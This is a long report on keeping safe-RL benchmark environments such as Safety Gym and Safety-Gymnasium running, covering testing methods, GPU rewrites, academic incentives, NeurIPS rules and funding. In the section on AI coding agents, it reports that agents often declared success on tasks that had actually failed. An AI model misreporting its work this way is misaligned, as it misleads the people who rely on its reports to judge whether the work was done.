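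The problem continued despite the restriction. JamesKCS (2022) reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* running ten million random steps without seeing a non-zero force.

Researchers in the 2019 thread disagreed about how much damage this had done. One argued that comparisons between algorithms were still valid if every algorithm had run on the same version of MuJoCo. Another worried that one algorithm might win with the zeros and a different one without them, so a paper could be internally consistent and still mislead readers about which algorithm was better.

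The task's name was no help because nobody at Gym had edited the task, and a version number marks only the changes that maintainers know about. Version numbers work well for known changes. In 2023, the Farama Foundation gave AntMaze, a maze task, a new number after fixing an error that made the reward always zero in one mode, according to its notes. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists other corrections that led to a new number, including one to a robot whose left foot had about twice as much friction as its right. But somebody then has to maintain several versions at once. The Farama Foundation still offers limited support for versions 2 and 3 so that people can reproduce old results.

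Other simulator changes also raise no error. MuJoCo no longer adds random noise to sensor readings but still accepts the setting for it, so an old robot file that relied on this noise will load normally and give the agent noise-free readings.

### Fewer dependencies, prebuilt packages and automatic tests

The fewer dependencies a project has, the less can break, but removing one means writing the missing code or finding a substitute. For example, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, Gymnasium replaced pygame with a compatible fork, pygame-ce, in April 2026 to support Python 3.14. The same substitution might help Safety-Gymnasium move to Python 3.11, since Ji and colleagues pin it to pygame 2.1.0.

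Prebuilt packages such as DeepMind's spare users the compiler errors that mujoco-py can cause, because its setup file on GitHub forces a new build during installation. However, the maintainer of a prebuilt package has to build a file for each operating system, processor type and Python version. Prebuilt files also require a minimum system version. In 2025, a year after support for CentOS 7 ended, MuJoCo's maintainers stopped building Linux packages for the standard based on it. A university cluster that still runs CentOS 7 can't install the newer packages.

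Automatic tests on new versions of Python give a maintainer early warning of breakage. They take little computing time, but someone has to read the results and make repairs. Many projects run their tests only when somebody changes the code, so a finished suite that nobody edits goes untested. Running the tests weekly would catch a new release of NumPy or Cython that breaks the suite.

An interface compliance check tests whether an environment accepts and returns data in the right form. Gymnasium's version is a function called `check_env`, which, as Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.utils.env_checker* shows, does the following:

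- It checks that observations are of the declared type and within the declared range, and warns if the range is unlimited.
- It resets the environment twice with the same seed and checks that the first observations match.
- It takes the same action after two identical resets and compares the results.
- It checks that the environment doesn't reuse old observations in a way that would let one overwrite another.

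Running `check_env` takes seconds and catches many careless porting mistakes. Safety-Gymnasium would need its converter first, because `check_env` expects five values from `step` and the suite returns six. But the function compares an environment only with itself, so if hazard zones stopped producing costs, both runs would match and the environment would still pass. It would also miss a port that reports time limits as true endings, because it tries only a few steps and the mistake appears at step 1,000.

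### A minimal test for a Safety Gym-like task

Catching those errors requires a reference trajectory, a recording of how the original environment responded to a fixed series of actions. Gym's maintainers used a similar method to compare versions of their robot tasks. Their test, in a copy published by Qodo, runs 1,000 actions in the old and new versions with the same seed and checks that the results match within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

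A small test set for the Point robot's Goal task, `SafetyPointGoal1-v0`, could work like this:

1. Install the suite in a container with its original dependencies.
2. Reset the environment with a fixed seed and save the position of every object.
3. Run four scripts of saved actions: 50 random moves, a short drive through the middle of a hazard zone, a short drive to the goal, and 1,000 steps of standing still. Record the observation, reward, cost and end-of-episode flags at every step.
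4. In the new version, use the same seed, restore the saved positions and repeat the actions.
5. Compare the two sets of results.

Step 4 restores the positions because a different random number generator can produce a different layout from the same seed.

Observations and rewards rarely match to the last digit, so the test needs a tolerance. Gymnasium's checker uses this rule:

|new − old| ≤ 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ × |old|

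In Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* example, the Point robot's accelerometer reads 9.81 because of gravity. The new reading could differ by about 0.0001 and still pass, while a lidar reading of 0.934 could differ by about 0.000019. The end-of-episode flags should match exactly. The cost should too, except on steps when the robot enters or leaves the zone, since a rounding difference could put it on the other side of the edge.

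Long recordings are less useful for checking physics because small errors grow. If a difference of 10⁻⁸ doubles every ten steps, it will be 1,024 times larger after 100 steps, which is enough to make a reading near zero fail the test even if nothing important has changed. The strict comparison should therefore cover only the three short scripts, with the long one used to check the flags.

| Change in the new version | Result |
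|---|---|
| Hazard zones produce no cost | Caught by the drive through the zone |
| A sensor always returns zero | Caught if the recorded reading was not zero |
| The robot has different physical settings | Caught soon after it starts moving |
| A time limit counts as a true ending | Caught, but only by the 1,000-step script |
| Two simultaneous violations cost 2 instead of 1 | Missed, because this task has only one source of cost |
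| Small physical differences affect long episodes | Probably missed |
| Camera images are black | Missed unless the recording includes images |
| The original has an error and the new version copies it | Missed |

A failed comparison shows that something changed, but a person still has to decide whether to reverse the change or give the task a new version number. The main drawback of this method is that someone has to make the recording while the original still runs, which is already difficult for Safety Gym.

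### Rewrites for graphics processors

Some developers are rewriting environments so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. Many use JAX, Google's library for fast numerical computing. MuJoCo has a JAX version called MJX, and since February 2026 it has also officially included Warp, another version for graphics processors.

Safe RL has begun to move to this software, but mostly through new tasks. The largest example is *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), from Eindhoven University of Technology. It has eight types of task on MJX, of which Goal, Push, Circle and Velocity come from Safety-Gymnasium. On three tasks that both suites have, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, while CRAX reached 340,000 to about a million, or 25 to 180 times as many. The full set of CRAX experiments took two weeks on one graphics processor, and Tomilin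 and colleagues estimate that the same work in Safety-Gymnasium would have taken almost a year. Safety-Gymnasium is still faster when running only a few copies of an environment at once.

The speed makes it practical to repeat training more times, which gives more precise results. In CRAX, the 95 percent confidence interval for a final score extended about 40 percent either side of the average with three training runs, and 22 percent with five. Many earlier safe RL results, including some of OpenAI's, are based on three runs.

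Scores on CRAX's navigation tasks can't be compared with scores on Safety-Gymnasium's, because Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made the tasks harder. They compared the suites on one closely matched task, the Ant robot with a speed limit, by training an agent in each. Both agents reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost near the limit of 25, but the CRAX agent needed about half as many steps. The two suites used different code for the learning algorithm, and MJX handles contact differently from ordinary MuJoCo, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference was responsible.

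*Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) shows that a rewrite can match the original environment more closely. It rewrites ZoneEnv, a navigation task in which the robot senses its surroundings by lidar, as in Safety Gym. Agents' success rates in the rewrite stayed within 1.1 percent of those in the original, and ten training runs of one algorithm took 3.7 minutes instead of 13.4 hours. The PyPI package that rewrites Safety Gym for MJX has no such published comparison.

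Environments rewritten in JAX still need upkeep, because JAX changes too. Gymnasium's maintainers had to repair their JAX converter after one update in 2025. MJX lacks some of ordinary MuJoCo's features, including certain types of collision, so not every task can be moved to it.

### AI agents that get old code running

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI coding agents can do this work. Most studies test only whether the code installs. *PIPer* (2025) trains a small model to write installation scripts and uses EnvBench, a benchmark of 329 Python repositories. A script passes if it finishes without an error and an automatic check finds no import problems, so it can pass even if the program does nothing useful.

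Agents' success at setting up software varies with its difficulty. *Environment-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that an earlier system, ExecutionAgent, set up 33 of 50 repositories, and adds that few studies have looked at how agents handle code migration. RL software can be especially hard to set up. *SetupX* (2026) classifies acme, DeepMind's library of RL algorithms, as highly difficult because it needs closely matched versions of TensorFlow and JAX, and the agent failed to set it up after several attempts.

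The most relevant test is *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which gave five models a paper, its code, a new virtual machine and 10 to 60 minutes to get the code working. A hidden test then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments. The researchers had confirmed that all 51 tasks were possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed the most, 51 percent, and GPT-5.4-Mini the fewest, 7.8 percent. No model succeeded on more than four of the ten oldest projects, which nobody had updated since 2020. Stronger models have come out since the test, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

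The types of failure may persist even as the rates change. Of 181 failed attempts, 82 ended in an obvious error such as a crash or a missing package. The other 99 passed the general checks for such errors and failed only the test specific to the paper. In 102 cases the agent chose to stop, and in 60 of those it reported success. One agent successfully ran a language-model training method on a toy example but never installed a package that the paper's experiment needed. An agent working on Safety Gym could make the same mistake if it tested only one step in an empty room and never entered a hazard zone.

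Agents can also make substantial repairs. In one task, a data-storage program from 2011 used commands its libraries no longer had. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file to translate the old commands into modern ones, edited eight other files and passed the test. Safety Gym needs a similar translation, from mujoco-py's commands to those of DeepMind's package.

### Checking that a rewritten environment measures the same thing

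Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, asked agents to rewrite whole environments and then tested whether the copies were equivalent. They covered five environments, including Pong, a Pokémon battle simulator and HalfCheetah, a running robot from MuJoCo. The agents worked through four levels of tests:

1. Test each component separately.
2. Test components together.
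3. Run 100 episodes in both versions with the same seeds and actions, and compare every step.
4. Train an agent in each version and test it in both.

HalfCheetah shows why the first two levels matter. With only the step-by-step comparison, the AI agent failed after 42 attempts because it could see that the motion was wrong but not why. One fault was a force with the wrong sign. Once the agent had tests for individual parts of the physics, it succeeded in five attempts. A maintainer using only the recordings described above could have the same trouble finding a fault.

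The fourth level can reveal differences that matter only to a skilled agent, since random actions never reach many situations. But its result for HalfCheetah is weaker than Karten and colleagues suggest. They count the two versions as equivalent if average scores differ by no more than 100 points, but agents trained in the new version averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the reference version, a difference of 107. Scores also varied so much between training runs that a comparison based on ten runs could easily miss a real difference or show a false one.

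The AI agents' work cost between $0.05 and about $6 per environment, though the highest figure is an estimate from part of the project. That is far less than a day of a programmer's time, but it excludes the researchers' work designing the tests, and every comparison needed a working reference version. Nobody appears to have published a translation of Safety Gym tested this way. Anyone who tries will first have to get the 2019 version working, probably in a container, and decide which of its known faults the copy should keep.

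## Surveys and publication rules: the rewards for maintaining research software

Most repairs that safety environments need are routine, but the researchers who could make them may gain little from doing so. A common explanation is that universities reward papers, so a researcher does better by building a new suite than by repairing an old one. Some evidence for this comes from surveys, the histories of thousands of repositories and the rules of NeurIPS, the conference that published Safety-Gymnasium.

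### Surveys of researchers and research software engineers

Much of the survey evidence comes from the UK's Software Sustainability Institute, which promotes better research software. *Report on the Second Workshop on Sustainable Software for Science* (2015) covers its 2014 survey of researchers, and *Requirements Engineering for Research Software* (2024) covers its 2022 survey of research software engineers. *Sustaining Research Software* (2019) covers a separate survey of US postdocs.

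| Survey | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| UK researchers, 2014 | 406 people at 15 universities | 92% used research software, 56% had written their own, and 71% had no formal training in software development |
| US postdocs, 2017 | Members of the National Postdoctoral Association | 95% used software, and 63% could not do their research without it |
| Research software engineers, 2022 | 1,324 people in 44 countries | About half spent most of their time developing software, and 53% reported a "bus factor" of one |

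A project's bus factor is the number of people who would have to leave before work on it stalled. Another 26 percent of the 2022 respondents reported a bus factor of two, so the safety environments are typical in depending on one or two people.

The 2022 survey results on time are harder to apply to maintenance. About 30 percent of respondents wanted more time for developing software, and 33 percent wanted more time for research. "Developing" could mean adding a feature or fixing an installation error, and the argument about incentives depends on distinguishing the two.

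*Report on the Fourth Workshop on Sustainable Software for Science* (2017) summarises an early survey in which UK research software engineers said they were satisfied with their jobs but found career progression difficult and opaque. *An Environment for Sustainable Research Software in Germany and Beyond* (2020), a German position paper, argues that software lasts only if the people leading it can stay, and that universities offer very few professional posts for them.

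These surveys are better evidence of how people feel about their careers than of what employers reward. They may also miss many of the people who write RL environments, who are often students and would not call themselves research software engineers. A stronger study would compare hiring and promotion between researchers who built new software and those who maintained old software.

### How long research code stays active

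*Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied 18,247 scientific projects, using language models to sort them by field and purpose. It counted a project as abandoned if it had no commits in the last six months of the data, and measured lifespan from the first commit to the last. The table shows average lifespans within a 15-year window.

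| Type of code | Average life |
|---|---|
| Written for one publication | 3.94 years |
| Tools for one scientific field | 6.52 years |
| Infrastructure for several fields | 7.44 years |
| All projects | 6.44 years |

Computer science projects had the shortest average life of any field, at 5.74 years. Projects lasted longer if more outside software depended on them, which fits the contrast between Gym and Safety Gym.

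At any given time, developers were about 14 percent less likely to abandon a project if someone on its core team had a US government email address, and about 8 percent more likely if someone on the team had a .edu address. Malviya Thakur and colleagues suggest that the short-term nature of academic work may explain the second result. But most universities outside the US don't use plain .edu addresses, so the .edu result is a poor guide to groups such as the one at Peking University.

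The paper compares scientific software projects with 36,494 non-scientific projects of similar size and age. Developers were about 8 percent less likely to abandon the scientific ones. Academic incentives therefore don't seem to make research software unusually short-lived, at least among established projects.

That qualification matters because the study left out most small projects. It included only those with more than 300 commits, at least three authors and more than six consecutive months of activity. mujoco-py (209 commits), OmniSafe (189), Safety-Gymnasium (70) and pycolab (27) would all have been excluded. Of 227,820 machine-learning projects listed on Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code, only 8,547 (under 4 percent) met the criteria. The rest were not necessarily abandoned, since a small program finished in a month would also fail to meet them.

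A six-month limit can also be misleading for projects that are updated only occasionally. According to the changelog for AI Safety Gridworlds, DeepMind left the project alone for eight months from August 2018 and for 14 months from August 2019, but updated it after each gap. A study that ended during either gap could have counted it as abandoned. Malviya Thakur and colleagues tried limits of up to 24 months and reached the same general conclusions, so this problem matters more when judging one project than when comparing thousands.

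Samples that include small repositories give less encouraging results. *FAIR and Open Computer Science Research Software* (2019) measured the lifespans of GitHub repositories linked to publications. Malviya Thakur and colleagues report that the median was 15 days in computational science and five years in computer science. The 15-day median suggests that many researchers upload their code around the time of publication and never change it again. The computer science median may be high because papers in that field often cite large frameworks maintained by companies as well as the authors' own code.

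### Why incentives might favour new suites

The argument has four premises:

1. Universities hire and promote researchers mainly for their papers.
2. Researchers can publish a new benchmark as a paper.
3. They usually can't publish a repair.
4. They choose work that helps their careers.

If all four are true, research groups will tend to build new suites and neglect old ones.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly testimony from people who work on research software. *Report on the Third Workshop on Sustainable Software for Science* (2016) criticises universities for penalising people who return from industry with fewer publications, even though industry jobs often teach the skills that research software needs. It also calls for academic credit for software work. The criticism is plausible, but people at such workshops have an interest in changing the system.

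NeurIPS started a Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 and included RL environments from the beginning. The track accepted 174 of 484 papers in its first year and 322 of 987 in 2023, according to *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024). Submissions reached 1,995 in 2025, and 84 percent of the papers accepted that year introduced new datasets, according to a NeurIPS review of the track.

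The third premise is only partly true. In its call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) welcomes audits of existing benchmarks, reproductions of earlier results and refinements to existing evaluations. A careful test of whether the adjusted Point and Car robots changed Safety Gym's scores would fit this description, but moving Safety-Gymnasium to a newer version of Python would not.

The fourth premise is the weakest, because people also maintain software they need themselves. Volunteers had been repairing Gym for more than three years before the paper on Gymnasium came out in 2024. They may have expected to publish a paper eventually, but there were much quicker ways to get one.

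### Citations, software journals and jobs in industry

However, maintenance may earn academic credit, because researchers cite tools that work. Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that developers were about 10 percent less likely to abandon a project if its README mentioned a publication or funding. The prospect of citations may have encouraged them to continue, but funding could equally explain the result.

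Citations reward the original team more than they reward anyone who takes over. If an outsider repaired Safety Gym, researchers who used it would probably still cite OpenAI's 2019 paper. The outsider would do better to publish a successor under a new name, as the Peking University group did.

Software journals offer another form of credit. The *Journal of Open Source Software* publishes short, peer-reviewed papers about research software, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* has a section for open-source projects, where the OmniSafe paper appeared. These journals let people publish useful software without a new scientific result. However, a project usually gets one such paper, so the credit comes near the start and years of later bug fixes earn little more. About 20 percent of repositories from the *Journal of Open Source Software* (446 of 2,200) met the size and activity criteria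 of Malviya Thakur and colleagues. That is a much higher share than for Papers with Code, but the journal's reviewers may select more substantial projects.

Maintainers can also build a reputation that helps them get a job in industry. HighwayEnv's maintainer works at Google DeepMind, for example, but this one case doesn't show that maintenance helped them get the job. Even if maintenance often leads to such jobs, they may take maintainers away from their projects, since a new employer might not give them time for the work.

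### New and continued suites in safe RL

Safe RL offers a rough test of the argument. At least seven suites with their own code have appeared since Safety Gym:

| New suite | Main reason to start again |
|---|---|
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | To use a free simulator |
| OpenSafety | Probably also to use a free simulator |
| safe-control-gym | To combine RL with control theory |
| Safety-Gymnasium | To replace mujoco-py and add tasks |
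| GUARD | To offer more robots, tasks and constraints |
| mjx-safety-gym | To run on graphics processors |
| CRAX | To run faster and make the tasks harder |

Over the same period, outsiders seem to have continued work on the code of only two older suites. Pihlakas's fork extends the AI Safety Gridworlds, and a packaged version of Bullet-Safety-Gym adapts it to Gymnasium. Nobody is known to maintain Safety Gym's original code.

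The seven-to-two split fits the incentive argument, but most of the new suites also had a technical reason to exist. MuJoCo was not free in 2020, and more work on Safety Gym could not have changed that. Moving to graphics processors means rewriting most of the code anyway. GUARD, which overlaps with Safety-Gymnasium, is the best example of duplication, but the developers of the two suites may not have known about each other until it was too late to combine their work.

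The count is also biased towards new suites, which tend to have names, websites and papers, while repairs to a private copy or an obscure fork are easy to miss.

Pihlakas's fork fits the argument because the papers based on it are about new tasks and the behaviour of agents. Making DeepMind's code run with newer interfaces was only a step towards that research. Attaching repairs to a publishable project may be the most realistic way for an academic to do them.

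*Research Software Engineering in 2030* (2023) predicts that recognition and support for successful software will reduce this kind of reinvention by the end of the decade. Safe RL shows little sign of that reduction so far, since CRAX came out in 2026.

### NeurIPS's rules on maintenance

NeurIPS decides which benchmarks it publishes, so it could make upkeep a condition of publication, and at first it tried to. NeurIPS (2021) announced that dataset authors would "bear responsibility for their maintenance", and gave the example of resolving violations of other people's rights. The first call for papers (NeurIPS, 2021) required a "hosting, licensing, and maintenance plan" for every new dataset. Authors could store the data wherever they chose, provided they ensured access and did the necessary maintenance.

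The calls from NeurIPS (2022), NeurIPS (2023) and NeurIPS (2024) kept this requirement. The calls from NeurIPS (2025) and NeurIPS (2026), when the track became "Evaluations & Datasets", did not include it.

| Year | Maintenance plan for new datasets | What reviewers considered |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Required | Whether the plan was "convincing" |
| 2023–2024 | Required | Whether the documentation explained how the authors would maintain the dataset |
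| 2025 | No requirement in the call | Whether they could get the data and run the code |
| 2026 | No requirement in the call | The same, with code compulsory for environments and benchmark suites |

It was never entirely clear how the plan applied to environments. The early rules required it for datasets, but the same list included instructions for simulation environments. Environment submissions had to link to an open-source repository and either use an existing framework or explain how to run the environment.

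The organisers replaced the plan with stricter rules on storage. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, explain that authors must now put datasets on a platform such as Hugging Face or Kaggle, or provide long-term access themselves. They must also include a machine-readable description in the Croissant format.

This is a sensible change for datasets, since a stored file stays the same and the platform does most of the work of keeping it available. But an environment can stop running even if none of its files change, as Safety Gym did. The data-storage rules also don't cover environments. According to the track's FAQ (NeurIPS, 2025), a benchmark that consists only of an environment has to follow the rules for code, which require it to be documented and executable at submission.

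An early version of the NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines listed a maintenance plan among the details that authors could add to a dataset's description. The later version from NeurIPS (2026) leaves it out of the minimum requirements. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines classify RL environments as datasets, but their mandatory checks do not include upkeep.

### The questions in *Datasheets for Datasets*

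Until 2024, NeurIPS also recommended several standard forms of documentation. One was the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A datasheet is a set of written answers to questions about a dataset. In summary, the questions on maintenance are:

- Who will support, host and maintain the dataset?
- How can users contact that person or organisation?
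- Is there a list of known errors?
- Will anyone update the dataset and, if so, how often, and how will users hear about it?
- If the data are about people, are there limits on how long anyone may keep them?
- Will older versions remain available?
- Can other people extend the dataset or contribute to it?

Most of these questions also apply to environments. For example, if DeepMind had answered the third and sixth for the gridworlds, researchers would have had a clearer warning about the 2020 correction to the box-pushing penalty.

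The biggest risk to Safety Gym, its reliance on outside software that could change, falls under another section of the datasheet, on the dataset's contents. In that section, authors must state whether the dataset relies on outside resources and whether anyone guarantees that those resources will stay the same. An honest answer for Safety Gym in 2019 would have named MuJoCo, mujoco-py and Gym, and admitted that nobody guaranteed they would stay the same.

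Even a complete datasheet is only a statement of intent. It doesn't commit anyone to a set number of years of maintenance or provide a replacement if the maintainer leaves.

### What happens after acceptance

Under its 2025 and 2026 rules, NeurIPS can reject a paper without review if reviewers can't get the data or code. It can also remove an accepted paper if the authors don't make their dataset public by the deadline for the final version. According to the FAQ from NeurIPS (2026), it can also remove a paper if the authors change the dataset after submission in a way that invalidates the reviews, but this applies only until NeurIPS publishes the proceedings.

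Neither these rules nor the early ones include a later check or a penalty for authors who stop maintaining their work. Under the early rules, reviewers could reject a paper with an unconvincing maintenance plan, but NeurIPS had no stated procedure for checking whether authors followed their plans.

Safety-Gymnasium shows how little the requirement could achieve. Ji and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS on 14 December 2023, under rules that still required a maintenance plan. By then, the group had stopped publishing releases. It may have kept to whatever plan it submitted, but the paper would remain in the proceedings even if it had not.

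An automatic installation test two years after publication would take little work and would at least show users which benchmarks still run. How NeurIPS should handle failures is less clear, but a public label with the date of the last successful test would be fairer than withdrawing the paper. Withdrawing a sound paper because a dependency has changed would damage the scientific record and punish people who may have left research.

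Checks before publication aren't complete either. NeurIPS surveyed 155 of its 2025 reviewers, and 11 percent had judged the datasets from the papers alone. About 10 percent had trouble getting the data, most often because of missing or broken links and very large files.

### Audits of benchmark quality

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 criteria. At least two researchers reviewed each benchmark. They gave 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. They considered an average score of 10 reasonably good.

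| Benchmarks | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For foundation models (16) | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Others (8) | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| All (24) | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 |

Benchmarks for foundation models (large, general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) scored lower on maintenance than the other benchmarks. There were only eight of the others, so the difference may be due to chance.

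The maintenance score covers whether developers check that the code still works, give users a way to report problems and name someone to contact. The average of 9.6 was just below the researchers' standard, but implementation was much weaker. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their original results, and another four had scripts for only some of the results. Without such a script, a new maintainer cannot easily confirm that a repaired benchmark behaves as it used to.

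The scores are an imperfect measure of upkeep. Reuel and colleagues gave every criterion equal weight, so adding an email address can earn as many points as testing the code regularly. They also deliberately included many popular benchmarks, which probably get more attention than a typical benchmark.

Bhardwaj and colleagues looked more closely at the documentation of 60 datasets that NeurIPS published from 2021 to 2023. Their checklist has 18 items, such as how the authors collected the data and whether others can find and reuse them. In the final round, which covered 30 of the datasets, the best met 86 percent of the minimum standards and the worst 39 percent. All 60 came out while NeurIPS required a maintenance plan, so its documentation rules did not produce consistent results. But the audit assessed what authors had written, so a dataset that scored well may still have been neglected.

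BetterBench also advises developers who can no longer maintain a benchmark to say so wherever they publish it. OpenAI did this with a notice on Safety Gym, and adding one takes almost no work.

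## Funding records: who pays for upkeep

Researchers who get little academic credit for repairs might still make them if somebody paid for their time. But a working environment is what economists call a public good. One laboratory's use of Safety Gym doesn't leave less for others, and once someone publishes a repair under an open licence, nobody can make other users pay for it. Few users therefore have a good reason to fund all of the upkeep, even though they all benefit from it.

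### The arithmetic of a shared repair

Suppose 100 research groups use an environment, and each loses two working days a year getting it to run. Suppose also that one maintainer could prevent the problem with 40 days' work.

- Without a maintainer, the groups spend 100 × 2 = 200 days.
- With a maintainer, the work takes 40 days.

The field as a whole would save 160 days, but a group that did the work alone would spend 40 days to save two. If all 100 groups shared the work equally, each would spend less than half a day on it. Any one of them could still save more time by free riding, the economists' term for contributing nothing and leaving the work to the other 99.

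More generally, if N groups each lose d days and upkeep takes C days, upkeep is worthwhile for the field when N × d is greater than C, but a single group has reason to do it only when d is greater than C. With the figures above, the field gains only if there are more than 20 groups, so a suite with a handful of users may not be worth maintaining.

The example probably exaggerates the waste, because the first group to solve a problem often posts the answer online, so later groups lose an hour instead of two days. But it leaves out the groups that give up and do different research.

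A large user may gain from doing the upkeep itself, even if everyone else uses the result for free. For example, a company with 25 teams that each lose two days would save 50 days by doing 40 days' work. DeepMind may be in this position with dm_control.

Forty days of work would cost about $14,000, judging by one grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that mostly supported AI safety. The LTFF gave the nonprofit Alignment Ecosystem Development $99,330 to build and maintain digital infrastructure for the field. The grant paid for the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time people for a year, along with some other expenses. Most programmes that fund open-source software make grants much larger than $14,000.

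### Programmes for scientific software

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, ran the best-known programme of this kind, Essential Open Source Software for Science. The programme spent $58 million on more than 230 projects over six rounds, an average of about $250,000 each, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026).

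The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Essential Open Source Software for Science* programme explicitly covered maintenance, along with new development and work with users. Its grantees include QIIME 2, which analyses microbes, the medical-imaging program 3D Slicer and Apache Arrow, a general library for handling data. Some of the money paid for work other than repairs, including two 3D Slicer grants that helped scientists in Africa and Latin America to use the program, partly through translation.

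The team behind the programme now runs a successor, the Open Source for Science Fund. It started in May 2026 with $20 million from the biomedical research funders Biohub and Wellcome. The fund offers up to $250,000 for specialised tools and up to $1 million for libraries that many fields use. Its first call was for software that supports the life sciences, which rules out most RL environments for now. The fund does not appear to have announced any grantees yet.

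The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded organisations more than code. Its first programme, Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems (POSE), paid for new bodies to manage open-source projects. NSF said the programme was not meant to fund the development of research tools or to support communities that already had plenty of resources. According to NSF, the first awards totalled nearly $8 million and went to more than 20 projects in areas such as materials science, renewable energy and natural hazards. A related security programme gave eight teams up to $1.5 million each over two years, NSF said.

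The replacement for POSE in 2026 has a budget of $40 million and covers both purposes. NSF's *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems (PESOSE)* sets out three types of award:

| Purpose | Maximum | Length | Expected awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning an organisation | $300,000 | 1 year | About 30 |
| Establishing or expanding one | $1.5 million | 2 years | About 10 |
| Improving security and privacy | $1.5 million | 2 years | About 10 |

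The planning awards can't pay for product development. The second type covers continuing development and testing, but its applicants need a plan for governance, recruitment and long-term finance. All applicants need three to five letters from outside users or contributors.

NSF also asks every proposal to advance at least one of five measures of success: datasets created or expanded, start-ups, new technologies or techniques, people hired into technical jobs, and new infrastructure. Maintaining existing software is not one of them. A maintainer could probably argue that a repaired benchmark leads to new techniques, but an applicant with something new to build has an easier case.

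Only US organisations can receive the money, and they can't use it to pay foreign partners, even as subcontractors. At universities, the person in charge needs a faculty post, a full-time research or teaching job, or a senior role in an open-source office. That would exclude a typical PhD student, and Jordan Terry was a PhD student when taking over Gym.

Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has supported engineers rather than individual projects. Its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software began in 2022 with a plan to spend $40 million over five years on teams at Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and the University of Washington. Salaried engineers can make repairs too small to justify a separate grant application.

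### Public money for widely used code

Germany has the clearest example of a government paying for upkeep. Its Sovereign Tech Fund, run by the state-owned Sovereign Tech Agency, started in 2022 after a flaw in Log4j threatened governments and companies around the world. Log4j is a small logging library maintained by volunteers. According to *Funding open source* (2025), a case study from the European Commission's Open Source Observatory (OSOR), campaigners argued that such software was a public good as essential as roads or bridges.

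By June 2025 the fund had put more than €24.6 million into over 60 projects, an average of about €400,000 each. It pays in stages as maintainers complete agreed work, and applicants can live anywhere. The minimum funding is €50,000, several times the cost of the 40-day repair in the example.

Applicants also have to show that other software depends on theirs. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Fund* gives programming libraries, communication protocols and encryption tools as examples, and excludes prototypes and programs for end users. The agency also considers whether a project is short of money. MuJoCo would do well on dependence but badly on financial need, because DeepMind already maintains it. Gymnasium has a better case, since much RL software connects to it and its volunteers still depend on donations.

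Dickison (2026), in *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*, describes one of the agency's latest commissions, which pays for nine pieces of work on the free operating system FreeBSD between October 2026 and January 2027, at an average of just under €52,000 each. Some are close to upkeep, such as moving FreeBSD's separate Java patches into the main Java project so that the FreeBSD developers no longer have to maintain them alone. Others are new features, including network support for containers, even though the money comes from a fund set up for maintenance.

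Government money can also arrive late. The fund's budget grew from €3.5 million in 2022 to €17 million in 2024, but parliament has to approve it every year. Work usually starts six months after an application, and when Germany had no approved budget in early 2025, the agency warned applicants of additional delays of up to several months. The total invested rose by only about €1.1 million between late 2024 and June 2025, and the budget delay is a likely reason. If a new version of Python breaks an environment, its users will probably want it repaired before work funded this way could start.

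The European Union may copy the German model. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026) reported in April that a group of member states had begun work on a pilot with the German agency. The pilot is still at the design stage. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, which closed on 30 November, asked developers which technologies to support.

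### Companies and volunteers

Companies tend to fund work that addresses their own concerns, mainly security. According to *Funding Opportunities*, a list from CURIOSS, a network of university open-source offices, GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund accepts individual maintainers and teams of up to three. That would suit most safety-environment projects, but the fund is for software security, and applicants need evidence of adoption and a defined system of governance. The same list includes fellowships of up to $25,000 from the US Department of Energy and NSF for people who promote high-quality scientific software.

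Companies can also sponsor a project directly, as eight major donors have done for the Farama Foundation, or let employees maintain software during working hours. The cost of that staff time is rarely public. If an engineer at Google DeepMind spends a day on HighwayEnv, outsiders can see the commit but not who paid for the work.

Volunteers have done much of the work on the environments in this history. They have no eligibility rules to meet and can start on the day something breaks. The work takes up their evenings and weekends, or time that a university is paying for as research. It doesn't appear in any grant database, so funding records understate how much work upkeep takes.

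An application to update Safety-Gymnasium shows how poorly the larger programmes fit this kind of work.

| Programme | Position in late 2026 | Main obstacle for Safety-Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source for Science Fund | Opened its first call in May | Life sciences come first |
| PESOSE | Open, with a deadline on 2 March 2027 | Peking University can't receive the money |
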